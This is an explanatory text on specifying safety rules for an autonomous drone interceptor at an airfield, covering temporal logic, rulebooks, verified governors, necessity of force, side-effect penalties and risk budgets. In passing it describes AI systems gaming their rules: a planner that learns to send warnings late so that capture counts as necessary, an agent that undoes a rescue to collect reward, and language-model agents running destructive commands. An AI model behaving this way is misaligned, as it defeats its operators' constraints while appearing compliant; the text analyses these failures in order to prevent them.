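*G ( G[0,30] ¬link → F[30,31] disarmed )*

*G* means "always", *F* means "at some point", ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and the numbers are seconds from the moment being checked. The formula means that at every moment, if the link is absent throughout the next 30 seconds, then the launcher is disarmed at some point between 30 and 31 seconds from that moment. The extra second gives the software time to react.

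Writing the rule this precisely also reveals a gap. A launcher that rearmed itself a few seconds after the link returned would satisfy the formula, even though only a person may restore it after deactivation. The designer can close the gap by replacing *disarmed* with *(disarmed W restored)*, where *W* means that the launcher stays disarmed until a person restores it, or forever if nobody does.

Some versions also measure by how much a flight satisfies or violates a formula. For "always stay inside the fence", a natural measure is the smallest distance to the fence during the flight, with distances outside the fence counted as negative. A value of 4 means that the interceptor stayed at least 4 metres inside the fence, and −3 means that it strayed as far as 3 metres outside.

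Temporal logic is less helpful when the robot cannot satisfy every requirement. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, points out that many methods combine all requirements into a single formula, which does not capture that some matter more than others. If the formula joins "stay inside the fence" and "avoid people" with "and", the interceptor makes it false by breaking either one. Earlier researchers ranked several temporal formulas and measured each violation by how long it lasted, whereas rulebooks allow each rule its own measure of violation.

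### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents the rulebook method, developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome complies and higher for worse violations. A speed rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the energy of the impact on human bodies. The rulebook ranks the rules by priority, though it may give two rules equal rank or leave them unranked relative to each other.

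One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less severely. When the rules form a single ranking, this means comparing the outcomes on the top rule first and moving to the next rule only if they tie. A car that can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double line will cross the line, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing double lines.

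Changing how rules are ranked can change what a car does. Censi and colleagues had a car plan its way past a stationary vehicle. The car left its lane when they ranked clearance above lane keeping, and stayed in it when they swapped the two rules.

Another of their experiments shows why people might dispute a ranking. They made the planner believe that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic,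 which made the impact faster but kept the car from being at fault. Censi and colleagues concluded that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set through public debate and regulation, not by engineers alone.

The number of rules adds to the difficulty. The company's production software had about 15, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200. Priorities can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may rank above staying on the correct side of the road.

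### The fence against a person

Suppose the interceptor is flying low beside the fence when it detects a technician on a mast ahead. It has three courses, with fictional figures:

| Course | Distance outside the fence | Chance of hitting the technician |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and stay inside | 0 metres | 2,000 in a million |
| Swerve across the fence | 15 metres | 10 in a million |
| Make a long detour | 400 metres | 9 in a million |

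A designer who uses a weighted sum might assign one penalty point per metre outside the fence, plus 5,000 points multiplied by the probability of a collision. Braking then scores 10 points, swerving 15.05 and the detour just over 400, so the interceptor brakes, with a 1 in 500 chance of hitting the technician. If the collision penalty is 10,000 points instead, braking scores 20 and swerving 15.1, so the interceptor swerves. The choice changes from braking to swerving at a collision penalty of about 7,500 points. Even at 10,000 points, the interceptor would brake if the swerve took it 25 metres outside the fence.

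A weighted sum can accept too much risk to people in exchange for gains on other goals. A strict ranking that puts "avoid a person" first prevents this. It rejects braking whatever the distance, because no number of metres can compensate for a greater chance of hitting someone. But it also rejects the swerve and sends the interceptor 400 metres outside the fence to reduce the risk by one in a million, because it puts any reduction in risk, however small, ahead of every other goal.

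Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks of March 2026 avoid this by giving each rule a threshold as well as a rank. The original method scored outcomes that had already happened, whereas a robot has to choose before it knows how people will react. The new method therefore calculates the risk of each course and counts only the excess:

*excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)*

Suppose the operator sets the threshold for hitting a person at 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million. Braking then has an excess of 1,900 in a million, while swerving and the detour both have zero. The fence rule breaks the tie, and the interceptor swerves. This is sensible, provided the risk figures also include people outside the fence, whom the table leaves out.

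Finding the best course is harder when there are thousands of possible manoeuvres. Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) presents an algorithm that can stop at any time and gives a bound on how far its answer might be from the best one. Wongpiromsarn applied it to a simulated car merging onto a motorway. The rules, from highest to lowest priority, were to avoid collisions, spare the car behind from hard braking, keep a safe gap, and maintain comfort. Two comfort rules shared the lowest rank and were combined in a weighted sum. Trading one against the other is harmless because neither protects anyone's life. The algorithm's guarantee depends on knowing a limit on how quickly the risk can change as the manoeuvre changes. A designer can calculate this limit for a simple test function, but not for the behaviour of real drivers.

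Holding fire satisfies every restriction on firing the net launcher, so those restrictions cannot conflict with each other and do not need a ranking. Conflicts arise when the interceptor has to do something, such as stay inside the fence, avoid a technician or land. The airfield can therefore put a strict governor on the launcher and use a ranking only for flight.

### What a proof about a governor covers

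Ten true-or-false conditions have 1,024 combinations, and only one of them permits the interceptor to fire. Test flights would miss most of the others. Formal verification checks mathematically whether a program satisfies a property in every case. In program model checking, a tool examines every possible execution of the program and returns any that violates the property as a counterexample.

Checking a rule against every detail of a robot's movement would be impossible. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) therefore separate the important decisions from flight control and give them to an "agent", a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Instead of exact sensor values, the agent usually receives a signal indicating whether a threshold has been reached, which keeps the number of cases manageable.

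For the airfield's governor, an engineer might want to prove that

*G ( fire → B(nobody below) )*

where *B* means "the agent believes that". At every moment, if the agent fires, it believes that nobody is below. Without the *B*, the formula would state that nobody is in fact below. If the camera overlooks a mechanic and the net brings the drone down on him, the formula with the *B* is still true, and the one without it is false.

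Fisher and colleagues aim to prove only the version about beliefs. They argue that nobody can model the real world precisely enough to prove the other version, and that people similarly judge each other by whether they made the safest choice given the information they had. They consider it most important to show that a system never knowingly chooses a dangerous option. Such a proof does not protect the mechanic from a bad camera, but it lets investigators rule out the decision program and look for the fault in the camera or the estimate.

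In *Towards verifiably ethical robot behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used the method to verify a governor that predicts the likely outcomes of each action and then applies safety and ethical rules to choose between them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, showed that an agent picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that a separate planner supplies the plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would affect. Checking then established that the agent chooses a plan that violates a principle only if all other available plans are worse. The proof holds even if the planner fails to label a plan that endangers people or never proposes a safer one, so a verified robot can still do harm.

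The method also restricts how engineers build the robot. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving such decisions to symbolic programs, whose choices a tool can check, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) follows that advice. The checker examines the same code that the robot will run, but in advance, so it does not slow the robot down. A learned planner, or a language model that receives its rules as text, fits this method less easily. Engineers can instead use a simple monitor to watch such a component as it runs, an approach known as runtime assurance.

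Even a complete proof depends on someone having chosen the right property to prove. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, treat this choice as an open problem and doubt that asking stakeholders about their values is enough to solve it. A poor choice can hide a mistake even in a simple rule. An interceptor with the mistaken condition "after 22:00 and before 05:00" never fires, because no time of day meets both requirements. It would therefore pass the check that it never fires outside the permitted hours, along with every other check of the form "it fires only if". To find the mistake, the engineer has to check whether the interceptor fires in any execution.

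## Engaging only when necessary

The ninth condition on the airfield's list, that no milder action would be enough, is still undefined. The operator has to decide what "necessary" means before a planner can calculate whether the condition is met, because soldiers, lawyers and philosophers use the word for four different requirements.

### Four meanings of necessity

Military necessity is the most permissive standard of necessity. Cole and colleagues define it as a warring party's right to take any measures that a successful operation requires and the law of armed conflict does not forbid. It applies even when nobody is under attack.

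Under Cole and colleagues' scheme, the right to use force in self-defence arises from a hostile act (an attack) or demonstrated hostile intent (a threat of imminent attack). Even then, forces may use it only if non-forceful alternatives are exhausted, unavailable or judged insufficient.

The principle of last resort requires anyone who uses force to have tried or ruled out the alternatives. Philosophers usually apply it to the decision to go to war. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, points out that the principle would be easy to apply if some alternative achieved all the same goods as war, but the alternatives often achieve less and sometimes risk additional harms.

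The principle of least force governs how much force to use once someone has decided to use any. Cole and colleagues list options from mere presence through warnings, physical pressure and batons to firearms, and expect people to choose the least harmful one that would work.

These requirements can lead to different orders in the same situation. Suppose the airfield is a military base in wartime, and an unarmed enemy supply drone hovers over the grass. It has ignored one warning. No aircraft is due for 15 minutes and nobody is nearby.

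| Meaning | Order to the interceptor |
|---|---|
| Military necessity | Net or ram the drone now, if that helps the operation |
| Self-defence | Hold fire, because no attack has begun or is imminent |
| Last resort | Repeat the warning and wait, and net the drone only if it stays |
| Least force | Once the base decides to use force, fire the net and do not ram |

The airfield's rule allows the interceptor to use force only as a last resort, and then only the least force needed. It does not require a threat to anyone, so the interceptor may net a hobbyist's stray drone if nothing milder would keep the drone off the runway.

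### Hostile act and hostile intent

An operator who preferred the self-defence standard would need a robot that recognises threats. A hostile act is often visible, but hostile intent combines a capability with an intention, which no sensor can measure. Cole and colleagues give examples of behaviour that may reveal hostile intent, such as aiming a weapon, closing to within weapon range, illuminating someone with radar or failing to respond to a warning. A robot can detect most of these, but they add that no checklist can establish hostile intent and that forces must use their best judgement. A drone that has lost contact with its pilot also fails to respond to warnings and may fly straight at the runway, so a robot that scores such signs can mistake a fault for an attack.

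Forces can also test the other party's intention. Cole and colleagues suggest hailing it, signalling, putting up a barrier, or changing course to see whether it maintains its attack profile. The last test suits a drone. If the interceptor moves 50 metres aside and the intruder turns towards it again, the intruder is probably following it, because a drone on a fixed route would not turn.

One suggested test is to illuminate the other party with fire-control radar, but radar illumination is also on the list of hostile signs. Two robots that each used both the tests and the list could therefore provoke each other, because each would treat the other's test as a hostile sign.

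### A condition that a planner can calculate

Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, refines the view that defensive harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by doing less harm. He argues that harm to bystanders must count, and that harm to each person must be weighted by how strong a claim they have to be spared. The standard must also depend on the evidence available to the defender. Otherwise, shooting an attacker would be unnecessary if a hidden button, unknown to the defender, would have raised a barrier between them. Almost all killing in self-defence would be unnecessary too, since a perfectly placed shot would nearly always have disabled the attacker without killing them.

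Necessity is harder to define when the defender's options differ in their chance of success. Suppose shooting the attacker works 90 per cent of the time, and disarming her, which breaks a rib, works 50 per cent of the time. The simple view requires the defender to disarm her, even if disarming works only 10 per cent of the time. If the definition instead excludes any alternative with a lower chance of success, the defender may kill her even if disarming works 85 per cent of the time. Lazar concludes that no threshold solves this, and that the defender has to compare the options in pairs and judge whether the extra harm is worth the extra protection.

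A robot can't make such a judgement without numbers, so the operator has to make part of it beforehand. A workable condition is that the robot may engage only if no available alternative, waiting included, achieves the purpose within a stated margin at less harm:

*necessary(a) ⇔ no b in A has both H(b) < H(a) and F(b) ≤ F(a) + δ*

Here *a* is the proposed engagement and *A* is the set of available courses of action. *H* is the expected harm of a course, *F* is the probability that the course fails to achieve the purpose, and *δ* is the margin, the most protection the operator will give up to avoid harm.

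To judge whether engaging is necessary, the robot must know its alternatives, the likely result of each, and what will happen if it does nothing. If its planner omits an option, such as switching on a floodlight, it will classify more captures as necessary than a better planner would, so the worse planner is allowed to fire more often. Lazar's standard avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonable agent would judge from the evidence. The operator can approximate that standard by giving the robot a minimum list of alternatives to consider, such as waiting, warning again, following the intruder and calling a guard.

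### The value of waiting

The interceptor's purpose is to keep intruders off the runway. If it fires at once, it captures 95 intruders in 100. Alternatively, it can warn the intruder, wait 20 seconds and capture it only if it is still there. Suppose 70 per cent of intruders leave during the wait. The others are harder to catch, so capture then succeeds 90 times in 100. The chance of an intrusion after waiting is

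*0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03*

or 3 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for an immediate capture. Waiting also reduces the number of engagements from 100 to 30 per 100 intruders. Capture is therefore not yet necessary, even with a margin of zero.

If only 40 per cent leave, the result is less clear.

| Course | Intrusions per 100 intruders | Engagements per 100 intruders |
|---|---|---|
| Capture at once | 5 | 100 |
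| Wait, 70 per cent leave | 3 | 30 |
| Wait, 40 per cent leave | 6 | 60 |

Waiting now allows one extra intrusion but avoids 40 engagements. The interceptor waits if the margin is one percentage point and fires if it is half a point. The rule must state the margin because no calculation can determine how much an avoided engagement is worth.

A fixed margin is crude because it ignores how many engagements waiting avoids. Suppose only 2 per cent of intruders leave, and capturing the rest later fails 6 per cent of the time. The chance of an intrusion after waiting is 5.9 per cent, which is within a margin of one point, so the interceptor has to wait even though this avoids only two engagements in 100. An exchange rate comes closer to Lazar's comparison of extra harm with extra protection. If the operator accepts one more intrusion only when waiting avoids at least 20 engagements, the interceptor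 waits when 40 per cent of intruders leave and fires when 2 per cent leave.

These figures hold only if no intruder reaches the runway during the wait, but at 20 metres per second an intruder covers 400 metres in that time. If 70 per cent leave and 3 per cent reach the runway before the wait ends, the chance of an intrusion rises to 5.7 per cent, and waiting is no longer the better way to protect the runway.

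With the original capture rates, waiting protects the airfield at least as well as firing if half or more of the intruders leave. The airfield can estimate this share only from intruders it has left alone for 20 seconds, so always firing at once provides no evidence. Even if 14 of 20 intruders left, that would be weak evidence that at least half do, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent.

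When the 20 seconds are over, the planner can again compare waiting with firing. It needs new figures, because the intruders most willing to leave have already gone. It must also measure the margin from the start of the encounter, because allowing one point for each new wait could give up five points of protection over five waits.

### Penalties on side effects

Alignment researchers have looked for a more general way to make machines do no more than a task needs, without anyone listing the harms to avoid. One approach deducts points when the machine changes the world. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues' *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), the machine receives at each step

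*task reward − β × d(s, s′)*

where *s* is the actual state of the world, *s′* is a baseline state for comparison, *d* measures the difference and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is

*d(s, s′) = average over all states x of max( R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0 )*

*R(s, x)* is 1 if the world is already in state *x*, lower if reaching *x* takes many steps, and 0 if *x* is out of reach. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across states. Wrecking an intruding drone puts every state in which it is intact out of reach. Following it with a light does not, so the penalty is smaller.

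The choice of baseline can produce strange behaviour. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with its starting state, a simulated agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment prevented both behaviours.

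This last baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. The car will crash if the agent stops steering, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in it. A flying interceptor has the same problem if "doing nothing" means idling its motors. Above a parked van, an idle interceptor would fall and smash the roof, so the penalty would not discourage it from damaging the roof in some other way. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, regard finding a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to judge performance against an agent that always delegates to a human. Delegation might also serve as a baseline for side effects, but the interceptor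 would still need a safe way to fly while the operator decides.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals:

*penalty = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |*

*Qᵢ(s, a)* measures how well the agent could still achieve goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent's reward is the task reward minus *λ* times the scaled penalty, which is the penalty divided by the agent's total ability to achieve the goals if it does nothing. The goals don't have to be about safety. In simple grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects.

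However, when *λ* exceeded 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the target ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal unachievable and brought the scaled penalty to 1. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − *λ* (−0.5 when *λ* was 1.5), while the reward for doing nothing was zero.

A penalty of this type can also reward inaction when someone needs help, which is worse than leaving a delivery robot idle. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) distinguishes a duty not to push people off a bridge from a duty to rescue a person who is drowning. An agent can fulfil the first duty by standing still, but the second requires it to change what would otherwise happen. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in either direction, so an agent can be penalised for a rescue but not for letting the person drown. Yet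 the airfield's operator would surely want the interceptor to sound an alarm when a drone is falling towards a mechanic.

Experiments with language-model agents confirm that a penalty needs to be paired with a reward. In every run in Li and Shi's *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty alone stopped succeeding at their task. On a set of computer tasks, agents trained with both a reward for the outcome and a penalty on specific destructive commands committed 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for agents rewarded only for the outcome, though both groups rarely completed the tasks. Penalising specific acts works when designers can name the forbidden act in advance. They cannot simply forbid firing the net, because whether it is wrong depends on the alternatives.

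### Satisficing

Satisficing means accepting a result that is good enough. In the standard version described in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018), an agent searches until it finds an action whose value exceeds an aspiration level, then keeps choosing that action. If no action reaches the level, it picks one at random.

This limits how well the robot tries to perform, but not how much harm it does. If the airfield sets the level at 94 per cent protection, immediate capture meets it, at 95 per cent. An interceptor that considers capture first will stop searching for other options and fire, even when waiting would give 97 per cent. If the level is 96 per cent and only 40 per cent of intruders leave, neither capturing immediately nor waiting meets it, and the interceptor chooses at random whether to fire.

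In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) let the operator specify a set of acceptable expected totals for several measures at once. Given an accurate model of the environment, their algorithm finds behaviour that stays within this set. The airfield could accept at most 6 intrusions and 65 engagements per 100 intruders. When 70 per cent leave, the interceptor could meet both limits by waiting every time. It could also meet them by tossing a coin and firing at once in half the cases, which gives 4 intrusions and 65 engagements, but 35 of the captures would be needless. Dima and colleagues therefore add safety criteria for choosing among acceptable actions. With least expected harm as the criterion, the interceptor would wait, as the necessity condition requires.

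### A robot that has left itself no milder option

The necessity condition compares only the options still available. Lazar imagines a defender standing on a pressure pad, with an attacker about to break his wrist. If he stays on the pad, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he steps off, another dart will put her in hospital for a year. Stepping off is necessary because his only alternative is worse, but it is still disproportionate to a broken wrist.

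A robot can itself create the conditions that make a capture count as necessary. Suppose an intruder is 1,000 metres from the runway and approaches at 20 metres per second, which gives the interceptor 50 seconds, and capture takes 15 seconds. If the interceptor warns the intruder immediately, it has time to wait 20 seconds before starting the capture. If it first spends 25 seconds getting into a good firing position, only 10 seconds remain for waiting. That is too short for the 20-second wait, so the capture may count as necessary. A planner rewarded for captures would therefore learn to send its warnings late.

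The operator can prevent this by requiring the interceptor to give the warning as soon as it detects an intruder, and by treating any alternative it wasted as still available. An interceptor that has wasted an alternative must then break off, and the intruder may reach the runway. This outcome is acceptable when the runway is empty. If an airliner is about to land, the operator may prefer a capture as the lesser evil, but has to write that exception into the rule. Operators can also cause the same problem themselves, for example by banning loudspeakers at night, which makes more captures necessary.

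### A machine that defends itself

Armed forces allow soldiers to act on a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent, because a soldier who waits for clearer evidence of hostile intent may die. A robot that waits risks only its own damage or destruction. *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence* finds no legal ground for excluding autonomous weapons in advance from use in self-defence, though this does not give the weapons a right to protect themselves. It argues that legality generally depends on how people programmed and activated them.

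The closest military rules are those for property. Cole and colleagues offer a rule that permits deadly force to defend property if losing it would probably lead to an imminent threat to someone's life. An interceptor might meet that test when hovering over a crowd but would not over empty grass.

Under the necessity condition, the robot's loss can likewise matter only for its effect on people and on the purpose. Suppose that during the 20-second wait 70 per cent of intruders leave, 10 per cent ram and destroy the interceptor, and 20 per cent stay. If all the ramming intruders go on to the runway, waiting leads to intrusion in 12 per cent of cases, and immediate capture is necessary unless the margin is at least seven points. If a second interceptor stands by and catches 90 per cent of the ramming intruders, waiting leads to intrusion in only 3 per cent of cases. The first interceptor should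 then wait, even though it will be destroyed in one encounter in ten, a risk no commander would ask a soldier to take to spare a drone.

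## Setting a risk tolerance and measuring against it

The airfield's risk tolerance is a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a person. The same threshold applies to a bruise and a death, and there is no limit on how many times a year the airfield can take that risk. To apply the threshold, the software also has to estimate the chance of injury within seconds, even though injuries are so rare that the airfield may never observe one.

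### Three ways to cap harm

The airfield's tolerance is a chance constraint, which caps the probability of harm. If *Z* is the harm from one engagement, measured in points, the constraint is

*P(Z > 0) ≤ α*

with *α* equal to 1 in 10,000. The operator could instead cap expected harm, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability:

*E[Z] ≤ h*

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages only the worst outcomes. The operator chooses a share *β*, such as the worst 1 in 10,000, and caps the average harm within it:

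*CVaR(β) = (1/β) ∫ VaR(u) du ≤ c, for u from 0 to β*

Here *VaR(u)*, the value at risk, is the lowest level of harm that the outcome exceeds with probability at most *u*. CVaR equals expected harm when *β* is 1 and approaches the worst possible harm as *β* approaches zero.

Suppose a bruise counts as 1 point and a death as 100, and the interceptor can catch an intruder either low over a work area or high above the fuel trucks.

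| | Low capture | High capture |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of injury | 40 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| Harm if it happens | 1 (a bruise) | 100 (a death) |
| Expected harm | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50 |

The airfield's chance constraint permits the high capture and forbids the low one. Expected harm is slightly lower for the low capture, and CVaR is 50 times lower. If the chance of a bruise rose to 60 in 10,000, expected harm would also favour the high capture, but CVaR would not change.

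Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue for measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR). In one of their examples, a robot chooses between losses of 1, 2 or 3 and losses of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent in both cases. The value at risk at the 30 per cent level is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises it accepts a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 billion. Minimising the sum of the average and the variance can also lead to a bad choice. Given four equally likely disturbances, a robot using that measure would choose losses of 2, 2, 3 and 4 over losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 because the first set varies less, even though the second is never worse. Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions.

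Expected harm and CVaR require the operator to decide how many bruises equal a death, and Majumdar and Pavone start from costs in money. The airfield can avoid this comparison by adding a second chance constraint that limits the probability of a death to, for example, 1 in 1,000,000. This would also rule out the high capture.

CVaR assessments can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose the operator caps the average of the worst two-thirds of outcomes at 10 points. On a calm night the harm is 20, 0 or 0 points with equal probability, and on a windy night it is 12, 8 or 8. The worst two outcomes average 10 on either night, so the capture is acceptable. But before anyone knows the wind, there are six equally likely outcomes and the worst four average 12, so the same capture is unacceptable. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure one stage at a time, working backwards from the end.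 This removes the inconsistency, but they concede that the resulting figure is harder to interpret.

### Per capture, per night or per year

If every capture carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one injury in 300 captures is

*1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03*

or about 3 per cent. The airfield's rule permits three captures a night, so the interceptor could reach 300 in 100 busy nights. A full year of such nights would raise the chance to about 10 per cent. An operator who finds 1 in 10,000 reassuring may not feel the same about 1 in 10, although the same rule permits both.

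A tolerance therefore needs a period. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) caps the chance of a collision by step *T* with a formula that has a fixed part and a part that grows with time:

*P(collision by step T) ≤ ρ₀ + δT*

Setting *δ* to zero gives a limit for one task, and setting *ρ₀* to zero gives a steady rate, such as a certain probability per million steps. If the airfield measured time in nights and set both values to 1 in 10,000, it would allow a total risk of about 1 per cent over 100 nights. The limit applies at the end of every night, so the interceptor could not use up the whole allowance in the first week.

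### Dividing a budget among engagements

To keep a mission within a total risk *ξ*, a planner can give each engagement its own share. The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, guarantees that the shares add up safely:

*P(at least one injury) ≤ γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₙ ≤ ξ*

Here *γ₁* is the maximum risk allowed for the first engagement, *γ₂* for the second, and so on. If a budget of 1 per cent is split equally among 300 captures, each is allowed a risk of 1 in 30,000, a third of the airfield's present tolerance. The bound holds even if the risks are linked, for instance because the same fog affects every capture in a night. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the bound to replace one limit on a whole plan with separate limits that software can handle more easily.

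The shares of risk need not be equal. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) traces the idea of risk allocation to work by Ono and Williams in 2008, and treats risk as a scarce resource that a planner should use where it helps most. In *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018), when some points on a path are safer than they need to be, the planner transfers their unused risk to points that exceed their share.

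Suppose the interceptor has a risk budget of 3 in 10,000 per night, and its first capture, over empty grass, carries a risk of only 0.2 in 10,000. A planner that can divide the budget freely among captures could then allow a risk of 2.5 in 10,000 for a capture beside a hangar. The total would be within the budget, but the second capture would carry 2.5 times the per-capture limit of 1 in 10,000. To protect the people beside the hangar, an operator has to keep the per-capture limit as well as the nightly budget.

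The software must also deduct the risk of each capture from the budget, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If it restored the 2.5 in 10,000 after each capture that injured no one, the budget would run out only after an injury.

The union bound can be too cautious, as *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) acknowledges. If the interceptor checks the ground 50 times during an approach and finds a 1 in 10,000 chance each time that somebody is in danger, the bound is 50 in 10,000. But if the only uncertainty is whether one mechanic is standing there throughout the approach, the true chance is still 1 in 10,000. The difference is tiny for the 300 separate captures, where the bound gives 3 per cent and the exact figure is 2.96 per cent.

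### Estimating the risk in flight

A risk budget is useful only if the robot can estimate how much risk each engagement will add. In the 2013 doctoral thesis *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, Ertle built an early version of dynamic risk assessment, which another researcher had proposed in 2008. The robot predicts the situations its possible actions could lead to, and a separate component rates their risk using general rules about hazards. The planner can then take these ratings into account. Ertle expected the rules to be incomplete and also studied ways for the robot to learn new ones.

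A simpler method adds up hazard scores. Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017), in *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats*, simulated a delivery rover under attack from a drone. The rover's score gave equal weight to the drone's distance, sound and speed and to the rover's battery. As the score passed successive thresholds, the rover fled, then fled in zigzags, then sought refuge. The method protects the robot, and the score does not include risk to bystanders. In the simulation, the rover calculated the drone's sound and speed from its distance, so an error in the distance would distort three-quarters of the score. The score is also not a probability, so an operator cannot use a value of 0.6 to determine whether the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000.

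Bush and Wang (2017), in *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels*, describe a system for guiding relief convoys after an earthquake. It divides the map into cells and stores an estimate of the chance that a vehicle can cross each cell safely, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. Multiplying these chances along a route gives the chance of getting through, assuming the cells are independent. The system sends scouts to the places that contribute most to the uncertainty, and may prompt the operator to intervene if a risk might exceed a threshold the operator has set.

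This is planning under partial observation, in which the robot can act to improve its knowledge before it acts on the target. Suppose the interceptor's software puts the chance that a mechanic is standing behind a parked truck at 2 per cent, and the chance that the falling drone would hit him if he is there at 5 per cent. The risk is 10 in 10,000, so the interceptor may not fire. It therefore flies to where its camera can see behind the truck. The camera overlooks a person 5 per cent of the time and never reports one who isn't there. If it shows nobody, the chance that the mechanic is there falls to

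*(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98) ≈ 0.001*

and the risk to 0.5 in 10,000. The interceptor may now fire, provided that nobody has walked into the area in the meantime.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

An estimator is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 1 in 100 of the captures it rates at a 1 in 100 risk injure someone. Calibration is not enough by itself, because an estimator that gave every capture the airfield's long-run average injury rate would be calibrated but would assign the same risk to a capture over an empty field as to one over a crowded field.

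Predictions of people's movements need a similar check. Conformal prediction turns recorded prediction errors into a safety margin, without any theory of how people walk. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, explain the standard procedure for a car and a pedestrian:

1. Record *N* walks and compare each with the predicted path.
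2. For each walk, note the largest distance between the person and the prediction.
3. Sort these distances and take the *k*-th smallest as the radius, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. Draw a tube with this radius around the next predicted path, and plan to stay clear of it.

The next walk then stays inside the tube with probability at least 1 − *α*. With 199 recorded walks and an *α* of 5 per cent, the radius is the 190th smallest distance.

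For an *α* of 1 in 10,000, the airfield would need at least 9,999 recorded walks. With exactly 9,999, the radius would be the largest error among them. With fewer, *k* exceeds *N* and the radius becomes infinite. *SentryVLA* (2026), which applies the method to robot arms, states this explicitly in a proof. The airfield could accept a looser tube, because a person who leaves it does not necessarily get hurt. A tube with an *α* of 1 per cent would be enough if at most 1 in 100 departures led to an injury, but the airfield would need separate evidence for that injury rate.

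The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the recorded walks and the new one would not change their joint probability. This assumption fails if the new walk comes from different conditions, such as a night shift when all the recordings were made during the day. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes such violations as all too common.

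Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all situations. *CLEAR* (2025) stresses that it may not hold under particular conditions. If it rains 10 per cent of the time, a tube could contain every walk in dry weather and only half of those in the rain, and still reach 95 per cent overall. The standard guarantee is also an average over the sets of recordings that the airfield might have collected, so coverage may be lower with the set it actually has. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts separately for the chance of getting such a set, but this requires the stronger assumption that the errors are independent and come from the same distribution.

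The robot itself can break the assumption, because people react to it. In a simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictor did not account for this. The tube was meant to contain 90 per cent of walks, but it contained almost none when its radius came from walks without any interaction. This does not mean that the car hit the pedestrian. Mechanics who look up and run when an interceptor dives could invalidate the airfield's recordings in the same way.

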